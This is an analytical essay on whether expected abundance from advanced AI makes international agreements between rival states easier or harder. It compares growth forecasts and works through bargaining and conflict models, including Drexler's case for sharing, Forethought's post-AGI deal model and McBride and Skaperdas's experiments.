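# Does Expected Abundance from AI Help or Hinder International Cooperation?

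## What is expected of AI, and what states might agree on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as programming, diagnosis or research. Many of the people who build it and some economists who study it expect it to multiply the world's output many times over. That belief, held before any of the wealth exists, is *expected abundance*. Governments that share it can either compete to have the most powerful systems or agree with their rivals on rules for building them. Does expecting great wealth make such agreement easier or harder to reach?

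Expected abundance from AI could plausibly help or hinder international cooperation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives grounds for both views. Growth could ease tensions between states, and scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. But writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, because a state that sees a rival pulling ahead has reason to act before it is too late. If the first country to build AI far more capable than any human could dominate the rest, the result is an *AI race*, in which each country speeds up for fear that another will get there first.

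A government can believe both the hopeful story and the gloomy one, because the first is about how much wealth there will be in total and the second is about who gets it first and what power comes with it. Whether expected abundance helps or hinders cooperation therefore depends on how large the expected gains are, whether achieving them requires cooperation, and what the states would be agreeing to.

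### How much growth forecasters expect

The US economy usually grows by about 2% a year. At the cautious end of the forecasts, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 0.93% to 1.16% to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) over ten years, or up to 1.56% if investment booms. He argues that most of the tasks AI can now affect are worth little, or AI cannot yet do them reliably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its "modest growth" scenario on his range. His estimate dates from 2024, but a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model is similar, at 1.5% by 2035.

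Small changes in assumptions can greatly change estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs. They estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Asked to assume "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.5%. They gave slow adoption, unfavourable demographics and infrastructure bottlenecks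 as reasons for expecting no sharp break. Most of the disagreement among experts was about how very capable AI would affect an economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. If that is right, impressive new AI systems will not be enough to settle the disagreement.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They still regard economic growth of 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and consider rates above 10% "extremely unlikely". Growth theory doesn't rule out such rates, but they require automation to spread fast through the whole economy, firms to find buyers for the extra output, and consumers to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods instead of turning to things that still need people or scarce materials. A RAND simulation of the years 2025 to 2045 produces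 slightly higher growth than the 4–5% baseline, with AI agents making the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

People inside the AI industry tend to expect more growth. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, of an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Anthropic's own economists are more guarded. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three futures in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the three. In the third, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed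 the work thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case was already too low.

The highest forecasts assume that robots can do physical work as well. Today, a firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of workers to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI and dextrous robots would remove this limit, because automated factories could build more automated factories. In their toy example, a factory can copy itself in two years, and three quarters of all factories work on making copies. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They think actual doubling times could range from months to a few years.

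*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reaches a similar result from data on US industry. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He finds that it could double roughly every year, and in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he stands by that estimate even if regulation is heavy.

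Automated research could also raise growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which better technology speeds up research and higher output funds more of it, making growth explosive within six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which research adds very little to growth. Much of the difference between the two results arises because the scenarios leave out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation.

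Annual percentages make these views look closer than they are. The table shows the cumulative effect of each rate if it held steady for fifteen years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Who expects something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | ordinary US growth |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.4 times | median respondent in Karger and colleagues |
| 4.5% | 16 years | 1.9 times | Moll and Imas, as a baseline |
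| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | Amodei's upper figure; the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times | Binder, for a fully automated economy |

The bottom row is a calculation, not a forecast. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, humanity now produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so using 10,000 times as much energy would take all of that sunlight.

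The rows also measure different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe physical production, which they note could grow much faster than GDP. When a product becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, employed a large share of American workers in 1900 and now yields less than 1% of US GDP. A country could therefore double its factories every year or two while its GDP rose much more slowly. Military rivals may worry more about each other's factories than about GDP, since factories can make weapons.

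### Wealth expected and wealth in hand

So far AI has added little to output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the US Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data center boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small relative to the spending because he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. Including the effect of the boom in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

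About half of Furman's 0.6% comes from spending by shareholders who feel richer because investors expect large profits later. Much of the rest comes from companies building for customers they hope to have. This is one model's estimate, but it suggests that most of AI's effect on the economy so far comes from expected wealth. That effect can disappear. Furman calculates that if the building boom ended and the share gains were lost, growth over the following year would fall by about half a percentage point.

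The distinction between having wealth and expecting it matters more between states. A government can use money it already has to compensate a rival, pay for inspectors or fund a treaty body. If it only expects the money, it can only promise to do these things, and its rival has to believe both the forecast and the promise. The two governments may also disagree about the forecast, given the range of forecasts in the table above. Agreeing before the wealth arrives does have one advantage, because nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI's rapid acceleration begins. Given the distinction between having and expecting wealth, evidence about how rich countries behave has to be applied with care to countries that only expect to become rich.

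Whether the wealth depends on cooperation also matters. Suppose a state's output is 100 today and would be 1,000 with advanced AI. If the chance of getting there is the same with or without an agreement, the size of the gain is no reason to sign. Now suppose that a race could end in war, or in AI systems that nobody controls, so that the chance of abundance is 60% without an agreement and 90% with one. Signing then raises expected output by 0.3 × 900, or 270. Suppose instead that abundance is certain but the agreement postpones it by ten years. If the state signs, it loses 900 in output for each year of delay. The numbers are invented, but they show how "abundance helps" and "abundance hurts" can both follow from sound reasoning. A larger gain strengthens the case for signing if a government believes an agreement makes abundance more likely, and the case against signing if it believes an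 agreement only delays it.

Forecasters seldom say which case they have in mind, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They predict a century's technological progress within a decade if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They add that even if some countries held back, a few others could press ahead and take the growth for themselves. Rendall and colleagues put more weight on war and loss of control, which makes the wealth seem to depend on restraint.

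### Restraint, standards and sharing

One of at least three kinds of cooperation at issue here is a *restraint agreement*, in which states agree to slow, limit or inspect the development of AI. Expected abundance means states give up more by signing one, since a pause delays new medicines and higher incomes along with the dangers. It also makes inspection harder to accept. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. A government will be less willing to reveal those secrets the more it expects to earn from them.

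Common safety standards are less demanding, since states could require the same tests, or the same precautions against theft and misuse, while letting development continue. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. They expect companies to join partly for fear of exclusion from lucrative markets. By that reasoning, companies have more incentive to comply if they expect a larger market. But the prospect of a larger market could also lead them to skimp on safety. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and he expects the consequences to grow as systems become more capable.

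*Benefit sharing* means giving other states part of the money, access or technology that AI yields. Expected abundance helps here because a share of a huge sum can be large for the recipient and still easy for the giver to spare. Karl Mueller, another contributor, lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to an attack on AI facilities. A state can therefore offer to share benefits in exchange for restraint, provided the recipient trusts it.

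### Five ideas behind the argument

Most of the disagreement over abundance and cooperation depends on a few concepts from economics and the study of conflict. *Diminishing marginal utility* is the assumption that extra wealth is worth less to someone who already has more. For example, a second car adds less to a household's life than the first did. Applied to states, the assumption suggests that a country sure of becoming rich gains little by also seizing its rival's share. Eric Drexler's case for agreement starts from this idea.

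The *prisoner's dilemma* is a situation in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back on AI and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

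Repetition can change this. The *shadow of the future* is the weight parties give to later payoffs when deciding what to do now. Two villages that will fish the same lake for decades have more reason to respect this year's quota than two crews about to leave. If the states above play every year, and a single breach ends cooperation for good, cheating gains 1 extra point once and loses 2 points in every later year. Holding back is then the better choice for any state that values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's, unless winning one round ends the game.

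A *commitment problem* arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would benefit from breaking it. A country might sincerely offer in 2027 to share its AI profits in 2040, but by then be too strong for anyone to force it to. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments, but that help would come after the most important promises had been made.

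The last two ideas stem from fear of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others, such as the ability to destroy every rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a slower route, in which one country's economy outgrows all the others combined. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that economic superiority would be enough. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that defenders could answer with decoys and other delivery systems, so even a state with an enormous AI-driven economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival is close to such an advantage may attack first,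 even if the advantage is technically impossible.

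## The view that abundance makes agreement worth more than victory

A state that won an AI race might control nearly everything that AI produces. Several writers argue that even a state with a good chance of winning should prefer to share, because half of an enormous total is worth almost as much to it as the whole, and it could lose everything by trying to take the whole. A state can accept this argument for purely selfish reasons, as long as it expects AI to create that much wealth.

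Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) present an early version of this view in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Since nobody knows who will build AI far more capable than humans, actors with diminishing marginal utility would benefit from something like insurance, in which whoever comes out ahead shares some of the gains. They think the same reasoning applies to power, at least for individuals, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Governments may see power differently.

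### Half of a thousandfold increase

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases his argument on the size of the expected gains. He presented it in a 2018 talk in London and developed it in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" describes futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The word comes from *Pareto-preferred*, the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

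Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed total, where each can gain only at the other's expense. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but if one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with much less than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, even the party left with a tenth has far more than it started with. Drexler suggests that such growth could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. In his example, billionaires would build starships and the world's poorest people would have orbital spacecraft.

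Drexler draws curves instead of calculating, so the numbers in this example are not his. The example uses his assumption of *logarithmic utility*, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Two states each have wealth of 0.5.

- If the total grows to 1.5, an equal split gives each state 0.75. Its utility rises by ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41. Taking 90% instead would give it 1.35 and add another ln(1.35/0.75), or 0.59.
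- If the total grows to 1,000, an equal split gives each state 500, and its utility rises by ln(500/0.5), or 6.91. Taking 90% would again add 0.59.

The extra share is therefore worth more than a state's entire gain from an equal split if growth is 50%, but less than a tenth of that gain if growth is thousandfold.

Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", because an attempt to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a state whose grab fails keeps the 0.5 it started with, and so gains no utility. With 50% growth, a successful grab raises its utility by 0.99, while an equal split raises it by a certain 0.41. Grabbing is then the better choice if its chance of failure is below 59%. With thousandfold growth, a successful grab raises utility by 7.50 and an equal split by 6.91, so grabbing is better only if its chance of failure is below 8%.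 Few governments could be that confident about a contest over a technology nobody has built yet.

These numbers don't support Drexler's stronger claim that the difference between getting 50% and 90% of the total becomes small when seen from the starting position. Under logarithmic utility, the difference stays at 0.59 however large the total becomes, and it is small only compared with what a state would lose by failing.

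Drexler addresses this in a footnote about a person who receives $100,000 a year. The logarithmic formula assigns the same value to an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 as to one from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler thinks most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their life. He concludes that no fixed formula works across such a range, and that the value of an outcome depends on the person's situation when choosing.

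A less drastic way to repair Drexler's stronger claim is to assume that governments are somewhat more cautious than the logarithmic formula implies. Economists measure how fast extra wealth loses value with an *index of relative risk aversion*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say that people usually have an index above 1, and they cite a figure of 1.4 from US guidelines on cost-benefit analysis. With an index of 1.4, the value of the extra share does shrink as the total grows, and the claim holds. The chance of failure at which grabbing stops being worthwhile is 54% with 50% growth but only 1.4% with thousandfold growth. It is hard to know whether governments are this cautious, since figures chosen for weighing people's incomes may not describe states.

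### How far ahead a government has to look

The footnote adds a condition, which Drexler repeats in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The states must face one large decision that covers the whole expansion, instead of a series of small ones. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen successive increases of 50%. A government that considers only the next increase will base its calculation on 50% growth every time, and will find grabbing attractive unless the attempt is more likely than not to fail.

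How much growth a government considers in a single decision depends on the forecast and on how far ahead it looks. The next table shows the same calculation, with logarithmic utility, for the growth rates discussed earlier over a fifteen-year horizon.

| Growth per year | Total after 15 years | Grabbing pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (median survey respondent) | 1.4 times today's | 61% |
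| 4.5% (Moll and Imas's baseline) | 1.9 times | 47% |
| 15% (Amodei's upper figure) | 8 times | 22% |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 51 times | 13% |
| 100% (Binder's fully automated economy) | about 33,000 times | 5% |

If a government accepts the typical economist's growth forecast, abundance does little to make agreement worth more than victory. The argument becomes strong only at the growth rates that people in the AI industry expect, and a thousandfold increase within fifteen years would require growth of about 58% a year. A shorter horizon weakens the argument further. Over five years, even with growth of 30% a year, a grab is still worthwhile if its chance of failure is below 31%.

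Drexler knew in 2018 that his argument would not sway governments that didn't share his expectations. He considered technologies realistic that policymakers did not find credible. He proposed that analysts start from milder assumptions, such as very cheap solar power and widespread automation, and work out policies that would appeal to groups as different as the US military and the Chinese Communist Party. They could draft agreements through track-two diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries). The drafts would then be ready when events forced governments to take the prospect of abundance seriously and fighting over resources in the South China Sea came to look absurd.

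### A sure share or a chance of everything

One of two reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse give for states to cooperate is that cooperation may make abundance more likely. They expect the United States and China to compete by default for a larger share of the world's resources, perhaps sabotaging each other, even though a smaller share of an abundance reached safely might give either state more than it could expect from winning.

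Even without diminishing marginal utility, a state can do better by cooperating if that makes abundance more likely. Suppose a state expects to end up with 80% of the total if it competes, but competition gives the world only a 50% chance of reaching abundance. On average it gets 40% of the possible total. If cooperation raises the chance to 90%, a share of 45% brings it slightly more, at 40.5%. The size of the total has almost no effect on this comparison, which depends mainly on how much safer cooperation is. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate that difference and offer the point only as a possibility. They also warn that the wealth might go to only a few people, or that governments might regulate much of it away.

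Their other reason is uncertainty about who will win. A state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. The two are equal on average, so any state with diminishing marginal utility will choose the guarantee. A state that had already won would have no reason to offer the others a guaranteed share.

The research group Forethought models this idea in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the model, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, and they agree on each country's odds of gaining the advantage.

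Suppose the odds are even. Using base-10 logarithms, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2. Each side would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is called the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. Splitting the total equally would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the chance of an American victory is *p*, the United States will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4*p*) units, and China any amount above 10^(4(1−*p*)). An equal split gives each side 5,000 units. The United States prefers that to the gamble if *p* is below about 0.92, and China does if *p* is above about 0.08, so both prefer it between those values. Outside them, the stronger side will insist on more than half, but both sides would still prefer some unequal split to the gamble.

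The *surplus* is what remains of the total after each side has received its minimum, and the two sides can negotiate how to divide it. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead. The figures below are rounded.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,580 | 6 | 8,410 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 3 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,690 |
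| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 880 |

The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks because the favourite demands more. Each rise in its chance of winning multiplies the amount it can insist on, while the underdog, which could already insist on almost nothing, can give up only a few units more. With a 99% chance of winning, the United States would demand at least 91% of everything.

Forethought concludes that both sides should make a deal as early as possible, whatever the current odds. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news in the coming year will move this to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. The surplus from a deal would then fall to 3,690 or rise to 9,580, an average of about 6,630, compared with 8,410 today. On average, China loses more than it gains by waiting, even though its odds might improve. The United States has some reason to wait, since the minimum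 it would accept tends to rise, but China can overcome this by offering it a larger share now.

Forethought's surplus overstates the loss from waiting, however. A later deal would still divide the same 10,000 units, so delay by itself would take away only the two sides' certainty about the terms. If they were sure to make a deal after the news and split any remaining surplus equally, waiting would be equivalent to a combined loss of about 520 units, or 5% of the total. The greater danger is that by then they won't make a deal at all. Forethought is only tentatively hopeful that anyone could enforce one.

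One argument against signing early is Forethought's worry that governments would commit themselves before they understood what they were giving away. Forethought compares this to Russian privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received vouchers for a share of the national wealth and most quickly sold them for trivial sums. It suggests safeguards such as a cap on how much of the future anyone can sign away and a procedure for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made.

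### When the size of the total stops mattering

Drexler's and Forethought's arguments both depend on diminishing marginal utility. If the two states in Forethought's model valued every unit equally, each would value an even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half the total, and the surplus would vanish. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful scenarios, lists diminishing utility among the assumptions behind the view that abundance aligns incentives. A government that mainly wants comfort and security for its citizens probably satisfies this assumption. One that wants to spread an ideology or a way of life as widely as possible might not, because it could always use another unit.

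Diminishing utility also explains more of Forethought's result than abundance does. Without growth, the two states would be gambling over the 20 units they already hold, with the loser still left with 1. An even gamble would be worth 4.5 units to each state, and an equal split would be worth 10. Both would prefer the split if each had between a 23% and a 77% chance of winning. Growth to 10,000 units widens that range considerably, but states that dislike risk would have reason to insure each other even without it.

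What the loser gets matters more. In Forethought's example, the loser ends up with a tenth of what it has today, however rich the world becomes. An alternative is to give the loser a tenth of the final total and the winner nine tenths, as Drexler does when dividing the gains after a successful grab. The table compares the two assumptions. Only the figures for 10,000 units and a loser with 1 unit are Forethought's; the others come from applying its formula to new cases.

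| Total to divide | Equal split | Even gamble is worth, if the loser gets 1 unit | Odds at which both prefer the split | Even gamble is worth, if the loser gets a tenth | Odds at which both prefer the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 23% to 77% | 6 | 27% to 73% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 8% to 92% | 3,000 | 27% to 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 5% to 95% | 300,000 | 27% to 73% |

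If the loser gets a tenth, an equal split is worth about 1.7 times the gamble at every size. Raising the total from 20 units to a million does not strengthen the case for a deal, because it improves winning and losing in the same proportion. Drexler's calculation also stops depending on the size of the total if a failed grab leaves a state with a tenth of the enlarged total instead of its original 0.5. Grabbing is then the better choice at any chance of failure below 27%, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold.

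Under logarithmic utility, then, expected abundance strengthens the case for agreement only if the losing side would miss out on the abundance. That could happen if a failed attempt to win led to a war that prevented the growth, or if the winner kept everything. It is less likely if the technology spreads, as most technologies have, or if the winner shares voluntarily.

Bostrom and colleagues think voluntary sharing would become very cheap. They imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, and they argue that it is crucial for such a state to give more than zero. If the winner in Forethought's model gave the loser 1% of the total, the loser would have 100 units, ten times what it has today. An equal split would then be worth five times the gamble, instead of fifty times. A state that expects the winner to be generous therefore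 gains less from a treaty, although it also has less reason to fear losing.

Forethought's assumption that both sides agree on the odds matters less. If both sides are too optimistic, and equally so, a deal that both prefer still exists as long as each puts its own chance of winning below about 92%. Above that level, their minimum demands add up to more than 10,000 units. If the loser gets a tenth of the total, though, the limit falls to 73%, and rival governments could easily be that confident. Drexler argues that no state can justify such confidence, because it can't know what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go, but a government could be that confident without justification.

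### What the two sides would be agreeing to

Forethought's deal would share the benefits of AI without obliging anyone to slow down. States would have less reason to race, since the winner would have to hand over half, but two states that were each sure of half might still hurry to get it. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the author's summary of the paper, objected on these grounds. If the United States and China were willing to cooperate at all, the reader would much prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. Another reader proposed that the two countries build a superintelligence jointly. The agreement in *Law-Following AI 3* would have the leading nations both refrain from racing and split the economic gains.

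Neither kind would automatically make the parties safe from each other. "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He thinks AI could also make it possible to build strong defences quickly and to check that others aren't preparing an attack. Without these abilities, a state might prefer half of the total and still fear what its rival would do with the other half.

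The time before a deal may be the most dangerous. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. Under Forethought's own numbers, states have a reason to scramble. If the two sides split the surplus equally, a state that negotiates with a 50% chance of winning gets 5,000 units. If it first raises its chance to 90%, it gets about 6,990 and its rival about 3,010. Both may prefer a deal to racing to the end, but each would still do better by racing for a while before signing.

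## The view that a larger prize sharpens rivalry

Rivals that agree to share AI's wealth usually keep spending money to be able to stop each other from taking more. A state that wins outright no longer has this expense. The case for sharing omits it when comparing a guaranteed part of the wealth with a gamble on all of it. In some economists' models, this saving makes conflict attractive, and the saving can grow as the expected future wealth grows.

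*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents an early model of repeated conflict in which rivals waste more when they value the future more highly, when their resources can grow faster and when they start out richer. The result about growth bears most directly on expected abundance. But the rivals in this model have no way to settle, as *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) points out. The model suggests that expected growth makes a conflict more wasteful, but it does not show that rivals would turn down a deal because of that growth.

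### Winning now to save on defence later

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, two sides compete for a prize in every period, and both keep spending on arms because neither can commit to disarming. If they settle, they divide the period's prize according to their bargaining strength. If they fight, they destroy part of that prize, but the loser is eliminated for good and the winner takes every later prize without having to arm.

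Settling is better than fighting when a fight would destroy more than it would save on arms, which is when *D* is larger than *δE*/(1 − *δ*). *D* is what a fight would destroy, *E* is what the two sides together spend on arms in each later period, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next period relative to the current one. The savings are worth *E* if *δ* is 0.5 and 9*E* if *δ* is 0.9. In the second case, if arms spending is 5% of the prize in each later period, fighting is better when it would destroy less than 45% of the prize.

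This reverses the usual effect of the shadow of the future, because a rival that has dropped out can't retaliate in later rounds.

Growth has much the same effect as a higher *δ*, since both make the future count for more. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two equally strong states have a combined output of 100 today and expect it to be *G* times as large in a single later period, which they weight at 0.9. Fighting destroys 40% of today's output and gives the winner all of the future output. If the states settle, they split everything equally, but each must spend 10% of the total future output on staying armed.

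- Settling is worth 50 + 0.9 × (50*G* − 10*G*), or 50 + 36*G*, to each state.
- Fighting is worth 30 + 0.9 × 50*G*, or 30 + 45*G*, on average.

Each state loses 20 today by fighting and gains 9*G* later, so fighting is worthwhile if *G*, the factor by which output will grow, is more than about 2.2. The table adds two variations.

| What the states expect | Settling is worth | Fighting is worth | Better choice |
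|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles | 122 | 120 | Settle |
| Output grows tenfold | 410 | 480 | Fight |
| Output grows tenfold, but armed peace costs each side only 10 units | 491 | 480 | Settle |
| Output is already ten times higher and stays there | 860 | 750 | Settle |

In this model, states fight while they only expect the tenfold output, because they have much less to lose then. Once they have it, they settle, because a fight would destroy 400 units of it.

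The danger also depends on arming costs growing with the prize. If armed peace costs each side a fixed 10 units, settling is better than fighting by 11 units whatever the growth rate. McBride and Skaperdas give a reason to expect costs to grow. When they let the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, each spends in proportion to what the winner would gain. A larger prize then affects whether the two sides fight only if it makes the future richer relative to the present. Making the prize larger by the same factor in every period has no effect, because the damage from a fight and the cost of arming grow together.

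Nuclear weapons might weaken the link between a country's wealth and how much it must spend on arms. An arsenal that can survive an attack deters a rival with a large economy about as well as it deters a rival with a small one, so a country whose output grows tenfold may not need ten times as many missiles. If safety instead depended on keeping up with a rival's AI, each side might have to spend a roughly constant share of its growing output on computing power and research.

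### Why the two views disagree

The states in the example care only about average winnings, which makes them risk-neutral. Drexler and Forethought instead assume that states would give up some average winnings to avoid losing everything. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from this difference.

If the value of output in each period rises only with its square root (an index of relative risk aversion of 0.5), settling is worth 15.1 and fighting 10.2 when output doubles. When output grows tenfold, settling is worth 25.1 and fighting 18.1. Settling is better in both cases, and its advantage increases with expected growth. Any index above about 0.24 makes settling better at every growth rate, and that threshold is far below the 1.4 in US guidelines on cost-benefit analysis.

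Such mild risk aversion is enough because the loser in the example gets nothing. A government that thinks it would survive defeat has more reason to gamble. If the loser could expect to keep a fifth of the future output, for example, the index of risk aversion would have to be at least 1, the value for logarithmic utility, for settling to be better at every growth rate.

High growth forecasts therefore strengthen both arguments. If the future in the example is fifteen years away, growth of 2.5% or 4.5% a year leaves output below the 2.2-fold threshold, and even risk-neutral states settle. At 15% a year, output grows eightfold and risk-neutral states fight. Drexler's case for sharing also becomes strong only at around that rate. Two governments could accept the same forecast and draw opposite conclusions because one is more afraid of losing.

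### Two experiments with a longer future

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played in pairs, with 100 points to divide in every round. If both chose "split", each received 50 points a round, minus 30 for the cost of arms. If either chose "flip", a virtual coin toss decided the winner, who received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The other player lost 30 points and then received nothing. Before choosing, the students learned the probability that the game would continue after each round.

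| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from flipping | Students who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students flipped far more often once flipping earned more points on average, but raising its advantage from 15 points to 75 had almost no further effect. When flipping was the worse choice, more than a quarter of students still flipped, and because one flip was enough to cause a conflict, only about half of the pairs settled.

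The result shows that people follow this incentive when they face it. It can't show that governments face it, because the experimenters fixed the cost of arms and gave the students no way to negotiate it down. They also varied how long the future was likely to last, not how rich it would be. The students earned about $30 each, so their willingness to gamble is weak evidence of how a government would treat a risk to the whole country.

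A second experiment, in Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), added a shift in power. In every round, one player, A, offers the other, B, part of a prize. If B rejects the offer, both pay a fifth of a prize and a lottery gives one of them every prize from then on. A has a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance later. This creates a commitment problem, because B knows A's offers will get worse after the first round.

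B's best choice depends on how likely the game is to continue. If there is a 70% chance of another round after each round, rejecting the first offer is worth about 2.1 prizes to B. Accepting is worth less than 1.6, even if A offers the whole first prize, because B would get little in later rounds. If the chance of another round is 30%, rejecting is worth 0.8 prizes, and B should accept any offer of at least 73% of the first prize.

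Tingley had 36 students play each version. In the first repetition, rejection rates were almost the same, at 54% with the longer future and 55% with the shorter one. In the second, when the players had more experience, B rejected 63% of first offers with the longer future and 51% with the shorter one (p = .08). The gap was clearer when A offered at least 70% of the prize. B rejected 61% of those offers with the longer future and 35% with the shorter one. The overall effect is fairly weak, but generous first offers often failed because they didn't address the later rounds. A country that expected AI to make its rival much stronger might reject a generous share of today's benefits for the same reason.

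### Holding out for better terms

Rivals that do not want to fight can still fail to agree. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation into two stages. First, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so they hold out until one gives in. Then they have to keep the deal, which he models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

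A deal is easier to keep when states expect to interact for longer, but it is also harder to reach. Each side has more reason to hold out for better terms, because the benefits will last longer and a year without a deal seems a small loss by comparison.

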